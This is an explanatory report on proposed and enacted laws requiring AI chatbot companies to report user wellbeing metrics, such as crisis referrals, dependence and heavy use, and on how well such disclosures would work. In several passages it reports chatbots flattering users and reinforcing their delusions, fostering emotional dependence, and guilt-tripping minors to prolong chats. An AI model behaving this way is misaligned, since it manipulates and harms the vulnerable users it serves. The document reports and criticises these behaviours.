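# Requiring AI companies to report user wellbeing metrics, and the likely effects

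## What wellbeing reporting is and how it is supposed to work

In wellbeing reporting, an AI chatbot company measures how its users fare and gives the results to people outside the company. These measurements, called wellbeing metrics, can include the share of users who say they feel lonelier, the share who regret the time they spent, and the share whose messages show signs of a suicidal crisis. Some wellbeing metrics are dependence indicators, which track how much users rely on a chatbot in ways that displace other people or interfere with daily life. Companies seldom publish any of these metrics. A law requiring them to would be a disclosure mandate, a legal duty to report specified information to the public or to a regulator.

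Companies freely publish engagement figures, such as weekly active users, messages sent or time spent. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December the company put its weekly users at about 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

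Even counts this simple can mislead. Faisal points out that the 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in February were on consumer plans only, while the December number includes business plans, so the apparent doubling overstates the growth. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief, reports that OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February. Including them brings the growth closer to 70%.

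Investors are one audience for such numbers. MiniMax is the Chinese company behind Talkie, a companion chatbot, meaning one that sustains a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. In its stock market listing document, MiniMax reported an average of 27.6 million monthly users and about 1.77 million paying users across all its consumer products in the first nine months of 2025. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, contained little about risks to people other than investors, and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover those risks.

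Engagement figures can't substitute for wellbeing metrics. Someone who opens a chatbot every night to practise Spanish is counted the same as someone who opens it every night because they have nobody else left to talk to.

### Three meanings of "disclosure"

Chatbot laws and proposals use the word "disclosure" for three different duties, and people can easily support one of them thinking it does what another does.

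One common requirement in US state legislation is to remind users that they are talking to software. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) finds it in California's and New York's companion chatbot laws and in measures from at least five other states. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) describes periodic notices as the most common legal answer to manipulative and addictive features. Researchers at Data & Society, the institute where Oduro works, spent more than a year interviewing chatbot users, therapists, clinicians and developers about emotional support from chatbots. The users mostly knew already that they weren't talking to a human. They used chatbots when they were alone, often to talk about shame or grief that they felt they could not take elsewhere, and they found it comforting anyway. Interviews can't show what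 percentage of users this describes, and small children may be different, but these give little reason to expect the reminder to have much effect.

The notice that a chatbot is not human also differs in kind from a reported figure. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes product warnings such as "fasten your seat belt" from transparency, because a warning gives people an expert's conclusion without the facts they need to reach their own. The notice is also the same for every chatbot, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

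Another duty is to describe safety protocols, such as what the company does when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Companies usually respond with a crisis referral, a message directing the user to a helpline or similar service. Readers of the description learn that this mechanism exists, but not how often it is triggered, how often it fails to trigger when it should, or what happens to the person afterwards.

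Wellbeing reporting requires companies to report measured outcomes, including how often something happened, over what period, and among how many people. Oduro proposes a version in which companies would send aggregate numbers to state attorneys general, including how often their systems detected a crisis, how often they missed one or raised a false alarm, and how long the handoff to human support took. These numbers mostly measure how the systems perform, rather than what happens to users. A company could cut the handoff time to a few seconds without anyone finding out whether users called the helpline.

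### The families of indicator

Candidate metrics come from four kinds of evidence. The examples below are illustrations, not figures that any company has to report.

| Family | Example | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User surveys | Share of a random sample of users who say they feel lonelier than three months ago | Users, by their own account |
| Classifier counts | Share of weekly users with at least one conversation labelled as showing suicidal planning | Users, by what they type |
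| Usage patterns | Share of users with a session of over three hours, or one after midnight, on most nights of the week | Users, by what they do |
| Tests of model behaviour | Share of scripted conversations in which the model encourages a simulated user to drop her friends | The product |

Of these methods, only surveys involve asking users directly, but many users don't respond, and those who do may not be representative.

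A classifier is an automated system that labels conversations, for example as showing emotional reliance. OpenAI used this approach for the estimates of users in distress that it published in October 2025. Companies can use these labels to calculate prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which something occurs during a stated period. Prevalence depends heavily on the denominator, the total by which the company divides its count. Suppose that one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 1.2 million people, each have one conversation that the classifier flags. If the average user has ten conversations a week, only one in 10,000 conversations is flagged, so the reported rate is ten times lower for the same amount of distress.

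Usage patterns cost little to collect because companies already log them, but they closely resemble engagement figures. A three-hour session at two in the morning might come from a teenager who can't stop or a nurse on a night shift, and a presentation to investors would count either as a success. Brookings contends that companion chatbots run on an engagement model, in which the company needs to keep users on for as long as possible. If so, long sessions would be both a warning sign in the company's wellbeing report and one of its commercial goals.

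Tests of model behaviour differ from the other measures because they involve no users. A tester writes a scenario, runs it many times and scores the replies. Outsiders can do this without reading anyone's private conversations, and the results describe only the product. Figures about users reflect both the chatbot's effect on people and the kind of people who use it. A chatbot that attracts lonely people will have lonely users even if it makes every one of them a little less lonely, and a naive reader of the published figure would conclude that it makes people lonelier. A model test can show that a chatbot flatters or clings to users, but not whether anyone is worse off as a result.

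### From a published figure to changed conduct

Publishing a wellbeing metric does not by itself make anyone less dependent on a chatbot. The theory of how it could help comes mostly from Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, policy scholars who have studied disclosure laws across many industries. They call the approach targeted transparency. *Targeting Transparency* describes it as a way for governments to pursue a specific objective by requiring disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. Its example is the US requirement to post calories on menus, which was meant to reduce obesity.

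A company knows things about its product that outsiders don't, and has good reasons to keep many of them secret. Journalists and rivals can uncover some, but Fung and colleagues note that only a government can compel disclosure or make every company use the same metric, format and timing.

They then describe a six-part "action cycle". A mandate (1) produces new information (2). Someone outside the company sees and weighs it (3), and acts differently as a result (4). The company notices the change and works out what it means (5), and then responds (6).

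Suppose a law requires companion chatbot companies to report the share of their users under 18 who are on the chatbot past midnight most nights. A parent sees one chatbot's figure in the app store, understands that 9% is high compared with a rival's 3%, and installs the rival. The first company's analysts notice that fewer families are signing up and attribute the drop to the midnight figure rather than to the rival's new advertising. The company then stops its chatbot from sending messages late at night.

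The cycle stops if any of these steps fails. Suppose four things have to happen: someone receives the figure, understands it, acts on it, and the company responds well. If we assume, for illustration, that each has a 70% chance, all four happen only about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). A series of steps can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to.

Two cases in Fung and colleagues show how much disclosure schemes vary in how well they work. In 1997 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Customers saw the grade when choosing where to eat, understood it without effort, and usually had another restaurant nearby. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that kitchens became cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. State schemes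 to disclose medical errors did badly by comparison. Telling an error from an ordinary bad outcome took investigation and expert judgement, few people were present when errors occurred, and most patients ignored the hospital report cards and kept asking their doctors and relatives.

Harm from chatbots looks more like the hospital case. It happens in private, and whether a given conversation made someone worse off is a matter of judgement. But the company has the advantage of a written record of every conversation.

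Fung and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that information matters only once it becomes part of how people already make decisions. It has to be useful to them, reach them at the right time and place, and be easy to understand. They also need a real alternative. Labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact partly because workers could not easily change jobs or working conditions. A user whose companion character has a year of their conversations in memory may also find it hard to switch.

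Disclosure rules can also change behavior without achieving their purpose, which Fung and colleagues describe as the difference between having effects and being effective. US lawmakers introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer. Many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they read the calories and ignored the saturated fat. The labels changed what people bought, but not always in the way lawmakers intended. A dependence indicator carries a similar risk, because a lonely adult looking for a warm, absorbing companion might take a high score for emotional attachment as a recommendation.

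A disclosure mandate also leaves the company to decide whether to change anything and what to change, whereas a rule gives it a clear instruction and a tax gives it a price. If subscribers leave after a bad figure is published, managers could conclude that the chatbot should be less clingy, or instead that it should be more charming.

### Who would receive the figures

The parent in the app store is only one possible reader, and maybe not the most promising.

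**Users and parents** can switch products, set limits or stop. Some will and many won't, so the benefit will be uneven. In *Transparency Policies*, Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) regard this unevenness as a limit of disclosure as a method. The US Congress banned leaded petrol rather than requiring labels and leaving drivers to choose, because lead can damage children's nervous systems and legislators would not accept that some communities would breathe more of it than others.

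**Investors** can sell their shares or question management. They have a financial reason to care about users' poor wellbeing when it threatens revenue through lawsuits or new regulation. Otherwise, they can benefit from users' dependence, because dependent users reliably keep subscribing.

Regulators can open an investigation, demand changes or write a rule without waiting for the public to notice anything. A confidential report to a regulator therefore skips several steps of the cycle, but it isn't transparency as Fung and his co-authors define it, because the public doesn't get the facts. Public pressure and regulatory action can support each other. Under a 1975 US law, banks must disclose their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Fung and his co-authors rate the law as highly effective, largely because advocacy groups used the data to press banks publicly and regulators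 weighed the same data when banks sought approval for mergers.

**Courts** become involved when someone sues, as in the late 2024 suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, which Brookings says brought companion chatbots to many adults' attention. In a case like that, a lawyer could use a company's own reported figures to argue that it knew about a risk and knew how common it was.

**Researchers**, journalists and campaign groups can check the methods and turn raw tables into something that other people will read. Environmental groups did this with US data on toxic pollution, ranking factories and making the results searchable by postal code. Intermediaries can also misread the data. Fung and colleagues recount that journalists treated pounds of chemicals released as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters". Managers responded by cutting pounds, which did not necessarily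 reduce the risk from the most toxic substances. People could easily make the same mistake with a raw count of crisis conversations, since the biggest chatbot would nearly always look worst.

Safety and environmental officers inside firms have used mandatory disclosure to win support for changes they had previously argued for without success, because their colleagues wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing number. Managers sometimes act before any figures are published. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out, and food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. In these cases, companies anticipated how outsiders would react and went straight to the last step of the action cycle, in which the company responds. A chatbot company could do this faster than most, since it can change its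 product's behaviour without waiting the three or four years that a car maker needs for a new design.

With this many possible readers, a mandate doesn't depend on any one of them, but it does depend on the figure being accurate and comparable across companies. Parents, investors, regulators and judges would all be using the same number, so if it is wrong, or if two companies calculate it differently, it would mislead all of them. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. The book makes agreement on measurement one of its conditions for using transparency at all. It gives schooling as an example of a field without that agreement, where parents, teachers and officials had years of test scores and still could not agree on what a good school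 was.

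## What companies must already report

The few laws that require chatbot companies to report on how users fare mostly rely on the number of crisis referrals a company issued in a year. California adopted this measure in October 2025, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243. From 1 July 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots in the state must report yearly to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. They must give the number of referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal ideation. The Office posts data from the reports on its website.

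Earlier drafts would also have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself, and to submit to audits. The count of times a chatbot raised suicide would have measured the product's behavior rather than its users'. The legislature kept only the count of helpline messages, which the law requires companies to send.

As enacted, SB 243 still requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This looks like a leftover from the drafts, because the law limits the report to listed items and no such measurement is among them. The limit also means that a company whose referrals doubled because its user base doubled would have to explain that outside the report.

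SB 243 also does not define how companies should count referrals. If a user talks about suicide for two hours and the helpline message appears thirty times, the company could report thirty referrals or one. The law does not specify whether to count referrals worldwide or only those to Californians, and for a large chatbot the worldwide total could be many times larger.

Oregon and Washington use the same count but have companies publish it themselves. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to post their number of referrals and their protocol on a public website by 31 December each year. Washington's HB 2225 also requires them to post the number on a public website. Both laws take effect in 2027. Anyone can read the figures without asking a state office, but comparing twenty chatbots may require finding twenty web pages. California's Office, by contrast,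 will have all the reports in one place.

Oregon's figures will also be old when published. Each report covers the previous calendar year, so a referral made in January 2027 might not appear in a published total until the last day of 2028. If the law is read literally, the first report would cover 2026, before the law took effect.

The states also differ in which chatbots they cover. California's definition includes any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, with exceptions for bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It could plausibly cover a general assistant like ChatGPT. Oregon's definition covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship. One feature it requires is asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, so it might not cover an assistant that waits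 for the user to bring up feelings.

Enforcement looks weak for the reporting duty in particular. In California and Oregon, users can sue only if they have suffered an injury. They can recover $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. A late or careless report seems unlikely to injure any particular user.

### Why a referral count is ambiguous

Suppose a chatbot has *N* conversations in a year. In a share *p* of them, the user really expresses suicidal thoughts, and the company's classifier detects a share *d* of those. It also flags a share *f* of the other conversations by mistake. If the company issues one referral for each flagged conversation, then:

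referrals = *N* × [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Take 100 million conversations, of which 0.1% involve suicidal thoughts. The classifier catches 40% of these and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. The company issues about 40,000 correct referrals and 10,000 mistaken ones, or 50,000 in total. The next year it reports 100,000. Any of four changes could explain the rise, as these invented figures show:

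| What happened | Referrals | Referrals per 10,000 conversations | Share of referrals that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 50,000 | 5 | 80% |
| Conversations doubled | 100,000 | 5 | 80% |
| False alarms rose from 0.01% to 0.06% | 100,000 | 10 | 40% |
| Detection improved from 40% to 90% | 100,000 | 10 | 90% |
| Suicidal conversations rose from 0.1% to 0.225% | 100,000 | 10 | 90% |

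California, Oregon and Washington require companies to report only the number of referrals, so a reader of the reports could not tell why that number rose or fell. A fall could mean that users are doing better, that they have left for a competitor, or that the company has made its classifier less sensitive.

Colorado has tried to fix this with its 2026 chatbot law, HB26-1263, which requires a yearly report to the Attorney General. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the law also lets the Attorney General require additional metrics needed to judge whether safeguards and crisis protocols work. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft dated 11 August, would add the total number of conversations in the same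 period and the share of referrals that went to users who really had expressed suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm. These two metrics correspond to the last two columns of the table.

With the extra figures, readers could recognize a doubling of conversations, because the rate would stay the same, and a surge in false alarms, because the share of correct referrals would drop. The last two rows would still be identical in every column, even though the company got better at finding people in crisis in one and more people were in crisis in the other. Readers could tell these two apart only if the company also reported how many cases it missed, which is part of Oduro's proposal for reports to state attorneys general.

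Counting missed cases requires reviewing many conversations. In the first year of the example, the classifier misses 60,000 suicidal conversations in 100 million conversations. Reviewers who read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would find about six. Colorado's draft requires companies to explain how they identify and measure failures to detect a crisis, and to report the values of the metrics they use, but it lets them choose the metrics.

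If companies don't report how many cases their systems miss, the accuracy figure could also make a worse system look better. For example, two chatbots might each have 10,000 conversations involving suicidal thoughts. The first issues 4,000 referrals, of which 3,600 are correct, and the second issues 12,000, of which 9,000 are correct. The first would report 90% accuracy and the second 75%, even though the first missed 6,400 of the 10,000 conversations and the second missed 1,000.

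Colorado's draft does not define what counts as one conversation in the denominator of the referral rate. ChatGPT users often start a new chat for each question, whereas someone with a companion character might continue one thread for a year. If each thread counts as one conversation, the companion chatbot would have a much higher referral rate for the same number of users in distress. Companies would also report user numbers only in broad tiers. The top tier begins at 10 million monthly users, so a chatbot with 11 million users would be in the same tier as one with a billion.

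It is also unclear how companies would decide which referrals were correct. The draft requires a validated method for measuring suicidal ideation or self-harm, such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale or one item from a standard depression questionnaire. Clinicians use these by asking a patient questions. A company would need to apply them to a chat log afterward or have the chatbot ask the questions.

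Still, Colorado's draft comes closest of these laws to requiring a wellbeing metric. Multiplying the number of referrals by the share that were correct, then dividing by the number of conversations, gives a minimum for the share of conversations that are suicidal. In the first year of the example, this minimum is 0.04%, while the true figure is 0.1%. The Department could also check a company's figures, because the draft lets it demand the underlying records within 30 days.

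The details may change. The Department issued a revised draft on 6 October and had not adopted final rules by its hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said the planned start date of 1 January 2027 left companies too little time (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules come out. That would probably keep the extra figures out of the first reports, which are due by 1 July 2027.

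### California's audits and the lost public report

California dropped the audits from SB 243 but included them the following year in SB 1119, this time to protect children. SB 1119 took its final form in September 2026. CalMatters (2026), a California news organisation that tracks state bills, has published the law's text and summaries of each draft.

From July 2027, SB 1119 requires companies to assess the risks a new or substantially modified companion chatbot poses to children before releasing it, including severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm. The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm, explain the methods, and justify relying only on public benchmarks if the company has run no tests of its own. The results could come from tests of how the model treats a simulated child, or from wellbeing metrics such as how children felt after a month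 of use. SB 1119 doesn't specify which evaluations to run, and it doesn't require companies to publish the assessment. The public gets a child safety policy that describes the chatbot's protections in general terms.

Companies must also hire independent auditors. For chatbots already on the market, the first audits are due by 1 January 2029, with later ones every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, which may excuse many firms that make only companion chatbots. Auditors check whether a company has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, and they review its safeguard tests. An audit can show that a company turned off push notifications for children by default, as the law requires, but it doesn't measure whether children slept better as a result.

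Few people see the full audit report. The lead auditor signs it under penalty of perjury. The company then writes a summary for the Attorney General, which an officer confirms is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The company also posts a "high-level summary" on its website. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential except when using it for enforcement. The legislature justified these limits by the need to protect companies' proprietary information.

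The bill's first detailed draft would have made more information public. It required auditors to send every report to the Attorney General within 90 days. The reports would generally have been confidential, but from 2028 the Attorney General would have had to publish a yearly report about them, giving parents and journalists an account of the whole industry from someone other than the companies.

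The third round of amendments removed the public report and weakened the risk assessment. Companies no longer had to assess the likelihood of harm to children every year. Before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot, they only had to summarise whatever evaluations they had done. However, this version made only the unredacted audit reports confidential, so redacted ones could still be published.

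The next round removed that possibility too, and ended the automatic delivery of audit reports to the Attorney General, who therefore no longer receives the full set that a yearly review would need. The companies' own summaries remain, but the law prescribes no common format or measurements, so a parent who read the summaries for two chatbots might still not know which was safer.

SB 1119 also requires the Attorney General to set up a public system by 2028 for consumers to submit complaints about companion chatbots. Complaints could alert officials to problems that audits miss, but they depend on people noticing a harm and knowing where to report it, so their number would be a poor guide to how common the harms are.

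### Minnesota's figures on heavy use

Minnesota requires much more detailed figures, but from social media platforms. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), section 325M.33 of the state's statutes, requires platforms to publish how much account holders use them at the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th, 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles. The figures must cover time spent, messages sent, comments, posts and other activity. The law probably doesn't cover chatbots that people use only to talk to software, but a chatbot law could easily copy its design.

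Percentiles can show heavy use that an average hides. Suppose a chatbot's ten million users spend an average of 20 minutes a day on it. They might each spend about 20 minutes, or most might spend five minutes while a small minority spend all evening. If the 99.9th percentile were nine hours, that would mean 10,000 people spend at least nine hours a day on the chatbot. Time spent is still an engagement figure, but a regulator would at least know how many such people to ask about.

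The percentiles Minnesota requires platforms to report cover all account holders, including people who never log in, which makes heavy use look rarer. If half of a platform's accounts are dormant, the 99th percentile of all accounts is only the 98th percentile of active ones. The statute also doesn't specify the period over which to measure time spent or how often to update the figures. One platform could publish a daily figure and another a monthly one, and neither would clearly have to replace it the following year.

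The law also requires platforms to publish, by percentile, how many notifications they send during each hour between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. This may be more useful for judging how a company treats its users, because it measures the company's behavior rather than theirs.

Platforms must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including its effect on how much people viewed or engaged with content that they rated as low quality. Companies usually give different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups, so if the group with the new version engages more with content it rates as low quality, the new version is the likely cause. A similar requirement for chatbots could reveal whether a more affectionate personality made people use a chatbot more without making them happier, if the company also asked them how they felt.

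In 2026 the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* amended section 325M.33 to require platforms to also explain, from July 2027, how they estimate account holders' ages. The amendment did not change the percentile figures or add new ones. Most of the act is a separate set of rules for accounts held by children aged 15 or younger. These rules require parental consent and ban features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay.

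### Dependence without a dependence indicator

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that ten of the twelve state laws have stricter requirements for minors, which generally include measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. They also identified four principles that run through the laws, none of which involves measuring how users fare: telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and restricting claims to be a licensed professional.

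Colorado's draft rules would require companies to report more about sexual content than about emotional dependence. In their yearly reports, companies would have to count the times a minor encountered sexual content and say how long they took to resolve complaints about it, but for emotional dependence they would only have to describe their methods. When judging whether a company has taken reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from simulating emotional dependence with minors, the Department would consider whether the company tests for specific behaviours, such as urging a child to keep conversations secret or using loneliness or guilt to prolong a chat.

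Sexual content is easier to count than guilt-tripping, since reviewers can usually agree on whether a message is sexually explicit. But a company that tests whether its chatbot guilt-trips a simulated child already has a failure rate. Colorado's Attorney General can require metrics on how well safeguards work, and that power seems broad enough to cover this rate.

China has gone furthest in making companies respond to dependence. A Chinese standards body listed addiction to and dependence on human-like AI products as risks in a 2025 safety framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Binding rules on AI services that provide ongoing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. Companies must not induce emotional dependency, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). When a user shows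 signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the company must remind them that the content comes from AI, and must display a reminder of usage time after every two consecutive hours.

Companies must also send safety assessments to provincial internet regulators before launching a service, after making major technical changes, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessments cover the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service, and how the company identifies and responds to extreme situations. Latham & Watkins does not list the number of dependent users among the required contents.

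This omission is striking because a company must identify people who show signs of excessive dependence before it can warn them, and counting them then takes almost no extra work. The figure would have serious flaws, since each company would set its own threshold and a stricter one would make its service look less addictive. Regulators could still ask for both the number and the threshold, and track how they change from year to year.

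The table below lists the main reporting duties. The final column shows whether each metric measures users' wellbeing. Colorado's entries are based on the August draft.

| Law | Metric | Recipient | Frequency | Start date | Measures wellbeing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts data online | Yearly | 1 July 2027 | Barely: counts messages sent by the company |
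| Oregon SB 1546 | Number of crisis referrals | The public, on a website | Yearly, by 31 December | 2027 | Barely, for the same reason |
| Washington HB 2225 | Number of crisis referrals | The public, on a website | Yearly | 2027 | Barely, for the same reason |
| Colorado HB26-1263 and draft rules | Crisis referrals, total conversations and share of referrals that were correct | Attorney General | Yearly, by 1 July | 2027 | Partly: gives a minimum prevalence of suicidal conversations |
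| Colorado HB26-1263 and draft rules | Users' ages and minors' encounters with sexual content | Attorney General | Yearly, by 1 July | 2027 | No |
| California SB 1119, risk assessment | Results of any evaluations of harm to children | Stays with the company; auditors can inspect it | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot | 1 July 2027 | Possibly: depends on the evaluations |
| California SB 1119, audit | Findings on compliance | Summaries to the Attorney General and the public; full report to the Attorney General for cause | Every two years | First audits due by 1 January 2029 | No |
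| Minnesota 325M.33 | Time spent and other use, at eight percentiles | The public, on the platform's website | Not specified | In force | No: engagement figures |
| Minnesota 325M.33 | Effects of product experiments on engagement with content users rate as high or low quality | The public, on the platform's website | Not specified | In force | Partly: reflects users' own judgement of content |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Number of users, their ages and usage duration | Provincial internet regulators | At launch, after major changes and at set user numbers | 15 July 2026 | No: engagement figures and demographics |

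## The case for requiring published figures

Most of the laws above leave the public without figures on how chatbot users fare. Some advocacy groups want companies to measure whether chatbots harm users or make them dependent, and to publish the results every few months.

Their most direct proposal is a model law, a text that legislators can adapt and introduce as a bill. Winters, Williams and Bouffard wrote the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. According to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026), more than 70 organisations support it, including National Nurses United, Oxfam America and Data & Society.

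Legislators in seven states introduced bills based on the model bill in 2026, and Representative Foushee introduced a federal version, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that New Jersey's version was still in committee in mid-November. Sponsors can change any part of the text, so their bills might not keep the model's reporting requirement.

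Under the model bill, a state's attorney general writes rules that set the metrics. Companies use them to assess their chatbot's risk of causing emotional dependence and compulsive usage, and post information about the assessment on their websites at least once a quarter. The bill covers users of all ages and any system that simulates conversation, so companies would have to report on general assistants like ChatGPT too. If a company knows or should know that a user is under 18, it must also turn off any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence or compulsive usage for that user.

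If the attorney general chooses the metrics, companies can't pick the ones that suit them. Ravi Iyer, a former Facebook research manager who helped design Minnesota's social media law, supports this principle. He argues in The Boston Globe's *The surgeon general has new social media guidelines* that companies should have to meet definitions of safety set by someone independent.

The bill specifies no metrics, so its value depends heavily on the rules, which might require a detailed table under one attorney general and a few paragraphs under another. Enforcement could also be difficult. Officials can sue a company that fails to publish, but users can sue only over the bill's privacy and transparency sections. The bill also bars the government from demanding chat logs without a wiretap warrant. That protects users, but it would make it hard for an attorney general to check a company's count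 against the conversations, and the bill doesn't require an independent audit.

### What companies would have to measure

A covered harm is a user's death, a suicide attempt, or a psychiatric emergency that leads to urgent medical treatment. The company usually can't see these events, because a user who stops writing may have died or switched to another chatbot. To count covered harms, companies would need reports from relatives, hospitals or coroners, and someone would have to judge whether the chatbot contributed.

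The bill defines emotional dependence as a pattern in what users do or write that suggests a chatbot has become one of their main sources of comfort or company. Its examples are users who say this outright, users who are distressed at the prospect of losing access, and users whose pattern of use suggests the chatbot is replacing human relationships. A classifier could search chat logs for such statements. The bill restricts companies from profiling users' emotions, but exempts analysis for safety or legal compliance.

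Chat logs contain little about the rest of a user's life, though. A woman who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening might talk to her sister for three. To find out whether the chatbot has replaced other people, the company would have to ask her, preferably more than once. The definition also doesn't require harm, so a housebound man who calls the chatbot his main comfort would count as dependent even if he was lonelier before he had it.

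Compulsive usage is "persistent and repetitive use" that significantly affects a major life activity, such as sleeping, eating, socialising or working. Companies can measure repetition from logs, but here too they would need surveys to measure the effect. Read literally, the definition also covers good effects, such as a student reading far more because they use a chatbot daily. The attorney general's rules would need to exclude these cases.

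### What outsiders can't find out for themselves

One argument for a mandate is that only the companies have the data. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which studies technology policy for the state's legislature, calls this "information asymmetry". Its *AI Chatbots* (2026) describes how companies guard their data and test results, so governments and researchers have to gather their own, slowly and often indirectly.

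Research on delusions shows how little data outsiders have. Paech, Lin and Haber (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages in chat logs from 19 people, many of them from a support group, who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm only 56.4% of the time, according to JCOTS. That result is worrying, but it doesn't show how often chatbots fail ordinary users, because the researchers looked for people who had already come to harm.

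The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 stories of delusional spirals, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Rodrigo, 2026). People choose whether to send in their stories, so the collection can't show how common such spirals are.

OpenAI can study its whole user base. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users (about 560,000 people) showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% (about 1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.15% (about 1.2 million) expressed suicidal intent. The numbers of people come from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* and are based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

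Outsiders can run surveys, which work well for common experiences. JCOTS cites a Pew survey in which 14% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. Surveys are much worse at tracking rare problems. If 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, a random sample of 5,000 would include seven or eight of them. If the next survey found 15, the rate might have doubled, or the increase might be due to chance.

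Researchers can also test chatbots with invented users. Jared Moore, a PhD candidate at Stanford, gave chatbots scripted mental health scenarios and found that they responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts only 80% of the time. Rodrigo reports that Moore then decided simulations weren't enough and began studying real conversations.

The argument is therefore strongest for rare problems and patterns of use, and weaker for anything that a survey or a scripted test can measure. It also depends on companies being able to turn their logs into accurate figures, and a company can have records of conversations without knowing how the people in them are doing.

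### Why voluntary figures aren't enough

OpenAI published its October 2025 estimates voluntarily. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's product safety team, pointed out in a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that the company gave no earlier estimates for comparison. The October rate might have been half the summer's rate or twice as high, so readers couldn't tell whether anything had improved.

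OpenAI said it had achieved a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. But this figure measures the chatbot's replies, and users could be doing just as badly as before.

Adler wants OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. He notes that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish regular reports on other kinds of safety data, and adds that laws may be needed too. In an earlier post, quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, he warned that companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good.

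A fixed schedule would take away companies' choice of when to publish. Suppose the share of users in crisis is 0.10%, 0.20%, 0.12% and 0.18% in four successive quarters. A company that publishes only the two lowest figures, both accurate, gives the public an average of 0.11%, when the average for the year is 0.15%.

A mandate could also make companies measure things they otherwise wouldn't. In spring 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced some users' delusions. According to Adler, the company later admitted that it hadn't tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, although such a test can cost less than $10 in computing power.

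Companies sometimes volunteer bad news, as OpenAI did when it published estimates that more than a million people a week were expressing suicidal intent to ChatGPT, but they can also stop. Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months or a year, which OpenAI had no duty to provide. JCOTS is pessimistic about relying on goodwill because it found that social media companies' voluntary commitments had largely failed to address harms.

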